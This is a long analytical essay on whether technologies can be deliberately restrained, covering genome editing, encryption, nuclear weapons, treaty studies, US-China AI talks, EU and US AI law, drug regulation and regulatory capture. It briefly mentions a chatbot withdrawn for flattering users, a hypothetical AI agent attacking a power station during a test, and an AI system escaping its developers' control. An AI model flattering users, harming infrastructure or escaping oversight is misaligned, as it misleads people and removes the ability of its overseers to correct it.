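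Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018, after a journalist found records of his project, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born the next year. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to grave risk for very little medical benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

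No government has since confirmed another edited birth, but the restraint looks less secure than it does for cloning. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing from backers including Sam Altman. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Both companies say they will establish safety first. Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering applications to use edited embryos, so a company that wanted to do so soon would have to go abroad.

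To avoid most inherited diseases, parents can have a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one instead of editing an embryo's genes. Selection works less well for parents who want traits that none of their embryos has. If editing became safe and could raise a child's intelligence, there would be more to gain from breaking restrictions on it, and rich parents whose country banned it would go to another.

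### Two attempts that failed

Britain banned the export of textile machinery from 1774 and had long forbidden skilled workers to emigrate. Its rivals had a great deal to gain from the machines, which spun far more thread per worker than any other method. Officials could search a ship for a spinning frame, but they had no way to detect what an emigrant remembered about building one. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and was running similar machines in Rhode Island within two years. William Cockerill did much the same in what is now Belgium. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

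Barnett and colleagues cite both this case and the American attempt to limit strong encryption in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities keep a spare key. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The export rules did not cover books, so his publisher later printed the code as a book, and people abroad scanned it into their computers.

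Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, a researcher had found a flaw in the Clipper chip, and few people bought it. In 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. To comply with those limits, American companies had built weak encryption into software for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick some browsers into using it.

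In both cases, one country tried to keep a useful technology from everyone else. No foreign government had agreed to help, and most had strong reasons not to. Asking all countries to accept the same limit is quite different, so these failures are better evidence about export controls than about treaties.

### Do substitutes decide the outcome?

The determinists claim that societies can restrain a technology only if something else does the same job, or if its advantages arrive slowly. The cases provide a rough test of this claim.

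| Technology | Gain from defecting | Substitute | Could others detect it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Partial, for countries with a nuclear-armed ally | Usually | Nine states have them; most others abstain |
| CFCs | Small | Few at first; industry developed more | Yes, from air samples | Almost gone |
| Recombinant DNA | A few months' lead | Synthetic DNA, for some experiments | Often, as scientists publish | A short delay and safer methods |
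| Human cloning | Small | Other fertility treatment | With difficulty | No confirmed birth |
| Edited embryos | Small so far | Embryo testing, for most diseases | With difficulty | Three known children |
| Textile machinery | Large | None | Rarely | Spread abroad within about 20 years |
| Strong encryption | Large | None | Rarely | Spread abroad within a few years |

Most of the table fits the claim. Restraint worked best where defectors had little to gain, and it failed for machinery and encryption, which had no substitute. The ozone case fits less well because many of the substitutes came after the decision, as in Drago's example of renewable energy. A determinist who looked only at the alternatives on sale in 1987 might have predicted that the Montreal Protocol would fail.

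Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure of control, since many countries built them and kept them. Control did fail to prevent their invention. But well over a hundred states have gone without them despite their military power, including rich states such as Japan and Germany that could have built them. A determinist can reply that American protection served as a substitute for those two, but Brazil and South Africa ended their weapons programs without such protection. If the determinist counts any reason for giving up the bomb as a substitute, no evidence could disprove the determinist's claim.

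Both failures in the table combined a large gain with poor detection and no agreement between countries, so neither side can tell which of these caused the failure. Nuclear weapons also offered a large gain, but detection was good and there was a treaty, and restraint partly held. The Soviet germ programme broke a treaty that had no inspections. These cases suggest that detection matters as well as the availability of substitutes, but there are too few of them to be sure.

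Whether control has worked also depends on what counts as success. Control prevented most countries from getting the bomb. It delayed recombinant DNA research by a year or two and had a longer effect on how that research was done, by getting laboratories to adopt safer methods. Barnett and colleagues already allow for delay and regulation, so the recombinant DNA case doesn't refute them. But people who think a single superintelligent system could kill everyone need prevention everywhere, and the nuclear record doesn't show that this is achievable. Nine nuclear powers are far better than 25, but in their view even one reckless AI developer could be enough to cause human extinction.

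### Choosing cases fairly

People can support either answer by choosing their examples. Supporters of control mention the ozone layer, and could add the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which states have largely kept. Determinists mention the printing press, and could add the limits states set on submarine attacks in the 1930s, which collapsed when war came.

Relying on famous cases also distorts the sample, though it is unclear whether it makes control look easier or harder than it is. A ban on something few people wanted is easy to keep and may look like an achievement. But if a decision stops a technology early enough, there may be no product for historians to write about.

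One remedy is to collect every study that meets criteria chosen in advance. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) did this for treaties between more than two countries. The researchers searched about 24,000 records, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine in a single statistical analysis.

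Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them.

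Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to improve results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because each country weakens the text a little.

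Inspections may be necessary for enforcement even though, without enforcement, they should show no benefit in the data. Suppose a state would gain 100 by cheating. It will comply only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 100. Perfect inspections therefore achieve nothing if the penalty is zero, and a penalty of 1,000 achieves nothing if the chance of detection is below 10 per cent.

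Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements provide for no oversight, and that independently verified compliance has declined for thirty years.

The statistics are also limited because they measure how clearly a study detected an effect rather than how much good the treaty did. To compare results as different as child labour and carbon emissions, Hoffman and colleagues converted each to a Z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). An estimated 1 per cent reduction in a harm, with a standard error of 0.25, therefore has a Z-score of 4, while an estimated 20 per cent reduction, with a standard error of 10, has a Z-score of only 2.

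States also choose which treaties to join, and a treaty that every state joins leaves no outsiders for comparison. The Montreal Protocol's effect may therefore be hard to measure with these methods. Still, the study is a good corrective to arguments that cite one famous success. An AI treaty will probably do little unless breaking it carries a penalty, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade.

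### "Our rivals will not stop"

The most common objection to restraining AI is that other countries will develop it anyway. According to this argument, if the United States slows down and China doesn't, the world will get the same dangerous technology a little later and under a worse government. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that authoritarian regimes had already used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

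The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) answers this objection in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make either of them more secure. He thinks it would do so only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, safety rules slowed developers down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first brought more security than hasty development took away.

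His evidence against a lasting lead is how fast China caught up. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Ideas spread through published research, leaks and researchers who changed jobs.

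Those figures are now old, and the gap has not closed steadily since. On an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi, whose new model led those that anyone can download, claimed a score of 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). This index and the earlier measure are too different to compare directly, but the index does not show parity.

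If a rival can copy advances within months, a country that relaxes its rules gains only a few months' lead, as Abiri says. But fast copying also means that a country that pauses for a year may fall behind by as much as it used to lead. Even a few months could be decisive if AI systems really have begun to speed up the development of their successors. His argument is strongest against giving up rules that cause little delay, such as tests before release, and much weaker against the fear that a long pause would give someone else the lead.

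How much rules slow companies down is a separate question, but China's own conduct bears on the objection. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public release. These rules reportedly forced the search company Baidu to hold back its chatbot for about six months. American politicians who say China has no AI rules are therefore wrong. However, much of that regulation protects the party's control over what people read. Baidu's case shows that Beijing will delay a product for its own purposes, but Abiri himself reports that it opposes any international framework that might contain its progress.

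Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. A country gains little from winning a race to build something it can't control, or that its enemies will soon copy. Both governments could recognise this without trusting each other. Cold War rivals agreed to limit their missiles on that basis, but they could also count each other's missiles by satellite.

### How AI compares

The most advanced AI has a supply chain at least as narrow as the bomb's. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need as much electricity as a city. A few governments acting together could therefore keep track of most of the computing power needed to train a leading model.

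Inspectors would learn less from this than nuclear inspectors learn from counting centrifuges, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. They would need to see records of what the chips had done, and companies and armies would hesitate to share those. The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. Abiri cites an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

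Controlling a trained AI model is similar to controlling encryption, because the model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, and many adaptations followed. Controls are therefore most likely to work before and during training, when a developer still needs thousands of chips, and very unlikely to work after the model is published.

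Abiri concludes that American limits on selling chips to China have not given the United States a lasting advantage. His best example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched a leading American model in January 2025 using Nvidia's H800 chips. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the limits, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows a gap in the rules more than it shows that controlling chips is futile. Its founder said in 2024 that his main problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not of money.

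The gain from defecting may be larger than in any of the earlier cases, since a country with much better AI might gain in science, business and war at once. Systems built for a single scientific task are partial substitutes, but they don't offer the same general advantage. On the four questions, then, AI is most like nuclear weapons while developers are training it and most like encryption afterwards.

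### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Neither side announced a limit on what its developers may build.

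Uppsala University's classification of arms control agreements ranks this kind of arrangement above those with no oversight and below those in which states report on themselves. The parties can raise concerns, but nothing requires them to act. Such an arrangement may still be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power station during a test, a quick explanation could prevent a war.

Even modest promises can be dropped. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first draft at the 2026 nuclear review conference contained similar language, but according to the United Nations the fourth draft omitted it, and the members failed to adopt even that draft. The earlier AI summits produced little more. Abiri observes that the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley Park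 in 2023 contained only one firm commitment, which was to meet again.

### Binding law on AI

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest general law. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

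An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States have passed laws anyway. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI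 Models* (2026).

These laws carry penalties, which most of the treaties studied by Hoffman and colleagues lacked, and the European fines could reach billions of euros for the largest companies. They also apply outside their own territory, because a company that wants European or Californian customers has to comply wherever it trains its models. The laws shape how developers work and what they disclose, but none limits how capable a model may become or how fast. A laboratory that sells nothing in Europe or America can ignore them.

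## What control costs and who captures it

Complying with these laws costs companies money and also harms their customers, partly because some products arrive late or never appear. Opponents of deliberate governance have measured some of these losses. They also argue that governments tend to act at the wrong time, and that regulated industries come to shape the rules.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, changing it has become "costly and slow". Leaded petrol fits this pattern. Americans could easily have given it up in 1925, but by the time the evidence was strong, removing the lead meant changing engines, refineries and petrol pumps across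 the country.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with his answer to it. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, so he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

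Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 more megawatts of electricity. One large power station would supply it most cheaply if the forecast is right. Ten small stations would cost more per megawatt, but if demand grows by only 300 megawatts, the region can stop after the third. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he was willing to give up some efficiency to keep it low. He distrusted projects that take years to build, come in large units and need a lot of capital. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

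He didn't think competition would keep options open by itself, because rivals can all end up perfecting the same design instead of exploring others. He also worried about experts. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, arrived at a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, which lasted partly because he dominated the field. The makers of leaded petrol funded much of his research.

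Genus and Stirling read Collingridge mainly as a writer on accountability, who wanted people affected by a technology to be able to challenge its experts and owners. They concede that he never explained who counts as affected or how people with little power would be heard. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems that need rapid, large-scale change, such as climate change.

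His advice applies to rules as well as machines. A law that lapses after five years unless legislators renew it has a low control cost, while an agency with thousands of staff and a dependent industry of consultants has a high one. He thought people should avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps, which counts against both publishing a dangerous AI model for anyone to download and creating a permanent world authority over AI.

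### Drug approval and thalidomide

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it. Until then they had only needed to show that it was safe. The law also removed the time limit on decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and gave it control over tests on people. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used a model fitted to the years before the law, based mainly on the size of the market, and it predicted about 41 a year. The actual number fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

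Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, demand for new drugs would have dropped after a few years of experience, but before 1962 it hardly did. He estimated patients' lost benefits at $300–400 million a year and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. Even on assumptions that favoured the law, it saved less than about $75 million a year on ineffective drugs. The net effect resembled a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

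According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman answered that the agency's judgement of importance was subjective. A more serious objection to Peltzman's analysis is that he treated steady demand as evidence that a drug works. Doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe and seldom run controlled trials, so they may prescribe a useless drug for years.

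His comparison with Britain doesn't depend on doctors' judgement. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. Having more drugs isn't always better, though. When senators challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, he named two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Doctors later found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

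Peltzman's article leaves out drug safety, and thalidomide shows how much that omission can matter. Companies sold this sedative in 46 countries, often for morning sickness, and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. At least 10,000 children were born with malformations. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that about 5,000 of them were in West Germany, which had no effective drug law.

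In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked thalidomide because its maker had not tested it adequately. Doctors still gave experimental tablets to about 20,000 patients, and Seidman reports that ten American women who took them had deformed babies. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had about 16,000 such babies.

Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the earlier law, which required only evidence of safety, though defenders of the 1962 law often cite the case. It is a strong argument for requiring approval before sale, and someone can accept it while also accepting Peltzman's figures as an argument against adding a requirement to prove that a drug works. The 1962 law has a better claim to credit for controlling the kind of casual experiments that harmed the ten American babies.

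### Rice, small firms and apps

In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer and their colleagues published a way to make rice grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in places where poor families eat little besides rice. The Philippines did not allow farmers to grow this "Golden Rice" until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

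Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because golden rice was delayed by a decade. They assumed that the rice had been ready since the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and in 2014 its developers reported that a later version yielded less than local varieties. The estimate therefore includes losses from ordinary problems in plant breeding as well as from regulation. But if regulation caused even a tenth of the loss, that would be 140,000 years of life.

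French labour law allows a cleaner test because many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents to measure innovation and found that the share of innovative firms fell sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their exports grew, firms just below the threshold also responded with much less innovation than other firms did, apparently because growth would bring the extra duties.

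Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent and welfare by at least 2.2 per cent. The dip below 50 employees is more certain than these totals, which depend on the model. The estimates also leave out whatever workers gain from safety committees. Aghion and colleagues found that the rules deterred small improvements but found no such effect on radical inventions. That offers some reassurance about AI, though a rule on employee numbers is very different from a rule on a particular technology.

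*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Fewer new apps also means fewer successful ones, and the paper's model implies that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

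The law covered nearly every app with European users at the same time, so there was no good comparison group, and Google was also changing its own requirements in 2018. The model also puts no value on privacy. It would count the disappearance of a torch app that sold its users' locations as a loss, even though the law was partly meant to stop such sales.

### Which costs were avoidable

Some of these costs come with any rule of the kind, while others come from how officials wrote or ran it.

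| Rule | Cost of having it at all | Cost of doing it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that drugs work | Trials take time and money, so makers abandon some useful drugs | Officials sit on finished applications |
| Approval of genetically modified crops | Safety tests delay every crop | Rules depend on how breeders made a plant, even when its traits pose little risk |
| French duties at 50 employees | Firms pay for councils and committees | Many duties arrive together with one extra worker |
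| Data protection | Firms give up some profitable uses of data | A student with one app faces much the same paperwork as a large company |

The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while they continued to appear in Britain, according to *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block heart drugs and distrusted almost everything companies told him. The agency's managers began to clear the bottleneck in 1970. In 1974 the pharmacologist William Wardell, one of the FDA's leading critics, told senators that the agency had improved markedly, although Congress hadn't changed the law.

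The covid vaccines are a more recent example. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time partly by preparing to manufacture the vaccines before the results came in, while governments shared the financial risk.

Better-designed regulation would still do some harm. Most of the loss that Aghion and colleagues estimate comes from firms innovating less once they reach a certain size, so introducing the duties gradually would probably recover only part of it. Any large agency will also employ some obstructive officials. Critics can therefore fairly treat some bad regulation as a normal result of regulating, just as critics of markets can treat ordinary fraud as a normal result of markets.

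### Regulatory capture

Regulation can also fail through regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation and benefits from it. The state can give established firms things they can't easily get for themselves, above all protection from new competitors.

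His explanation is that a few firms with a lot at stake will organise, while millions of people with a little at stake won't. Suppose a rule lets five airlines charge 50 million passengers an extra $2 each. Each airline gains $20 million and can afford to hire lobbyists, but no passenger will travel to Washington to save $2. The American agency in charge of air routes approved no new major airlines for 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Congress ended that system in 1978, so capture can be undone, but by then passengers had paid for it for decades.

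However, regulation can be costly without being captured by industry. Peltzman thought the 1962 drug law did great harm, but he found it difficult to explain as a disguised cartel.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture on thin evidence. They would require an accuser to say what the public interest was, show that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry had sought this change and plausibly caused it. An established firm's success under a rule is not enough to prove capture. In earlier work, Carpenter showed that a regulator may approve familiar companies' products faster simply because it knows more about those companies.

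Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that restrain it. They think governments can limit both without giving up regulation. An agency can take advice from experts who don't depend on the industry, and a state can pay an advocate to argue for consumers, as Texas does for insurance.

### Rules that AI companies help to write

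In June 2026 OpenAI published a "blueprint for democratic governance" of advanced AI. Around the same time, Amodei called for binding regulation like that of cars, aircraft and medicines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. In September, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown by saying that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

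Critics on the right fear rules that are too burdensome for small companies. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that outside audits and federal approvals would protect the leaders from new rivals. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of a developer's $50 billion in sales, but half of a start-up's $10 million. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* adds that liability grows with the damage a product does, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability. Sacks also disputes that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

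Critics on the left fear that rules will be too weak for large companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. OpenAI's blueprint would give the main role to a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Los Angeles Times doubts that the centre could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to the institute's consortium on AI standards. It compares the proposal to what the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried wanted in 2022, which was for an overstretched agency to regulate his industry instead of a stronger and more sceptical one.

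An article in City Journal defends letting the industry design its own rules. It proposes a body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which is private but answers to a federal agency. Companies know their own technology and could update the rules faster than Congress. But the article also recommends self-regulation as a way to avoid outside regulation, which the critics on the left suspect is its real purpose.

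The developers may also be asking for rules because they are genuinely worried, since the people who build the most advanced models are often the first to see them misbehave. Amodei was writing about AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a Californian law that places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which suggests the company was not trying to keep start-ups out.

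Sincerity and self-interest can also lead to the same request. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competitors. Nobody needs to settle which group Amodei belongs to in order to judge a proposed rule. It is more useful to look at what the companies support when safety and profit point in different directions:

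- **Small companies.** A developer that mainly wants safety should accept exemptions for firms whose models pose little danger. One that wants protection will oppose them or ask for fixed fees that everyone must pay.
- **Auditors.** A worried developer has little reason to object if the government chooses its auditor.
- **Liability.** Audits cost the leaders little, but full liability for harm to strangers could cost them a great deal.
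- **Private lobbying.** Emails and draft amendments would show whether a company asks legislators for the same things it asks for in public.

The form of a speed limit also affects who benefits from it. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability measure and a rival's scores 80. The leader stays ahead if the law lets every developer improve by 10 points a year, but the rival can catch up if the law slows only models that score above 100. Amodei has written that coordinated pacing would let the leaders keep their commercial advantage, so his reaction to the second kind of limit would help show whether his support for pacing depends on that advantage.

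Signs of the first kind of capture would be fewer new developers and higher prices after a law takes effect, with no drop in dangerous faults. Signs of the second would be audits that almost nobody fails, followed by accidents that the auditors should have foreseen. AI laws are too new for either kind of evidence to exist yet.

### Errors of delay and errors of haste

Regulators have an incentive to move too slowly. According to Seidman, Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had often held hearings to criticise the approval of a drug, but that he couldn't find one into a failure to approve. Companies have an incentive to move too fast, because they don't bear all the harm they cause. So neither can be relied on to find the right pace alone.

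Sam Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. People accept a similar trade-off with every useful medicine. Delay can also kill people, and nobody can undo those deaths or the ones a technology causes. But mistakes can differ in whether the losses stop once people discover the error.

Regulators can end most errors of delay by approving the product later. In 1977 an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The agency approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy. The FDA's refusal in the early 1960s did not prevent the drug's later use, when its dangers were known.

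Companies can stop many hasty releases too, by withdrawing the product, as they did with thalidomide and as OpenAI did with a chatbot that flattered its users. For products like that chatbot, long delays before release are hard to justify. But nobody can recall an engineered virus or a published model, and an AI system that has escaped its developers' control may also be impossible to recall. In such cases, a mistaken delay is much easier to correct than a mistaken release.

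This advantage disappears if the delay becomes permanent. The FDA held up heart drugs for years, and Golden Rice was still in court more than two decades after its invention. A country that waits may also lose a lead it can't regain. A law that delays an AI model's release should therefore set a date by which the regulator must show evidence of danger or allow it. The law should also let the developer, and patients or others who would benefit, challenge the delay in court.
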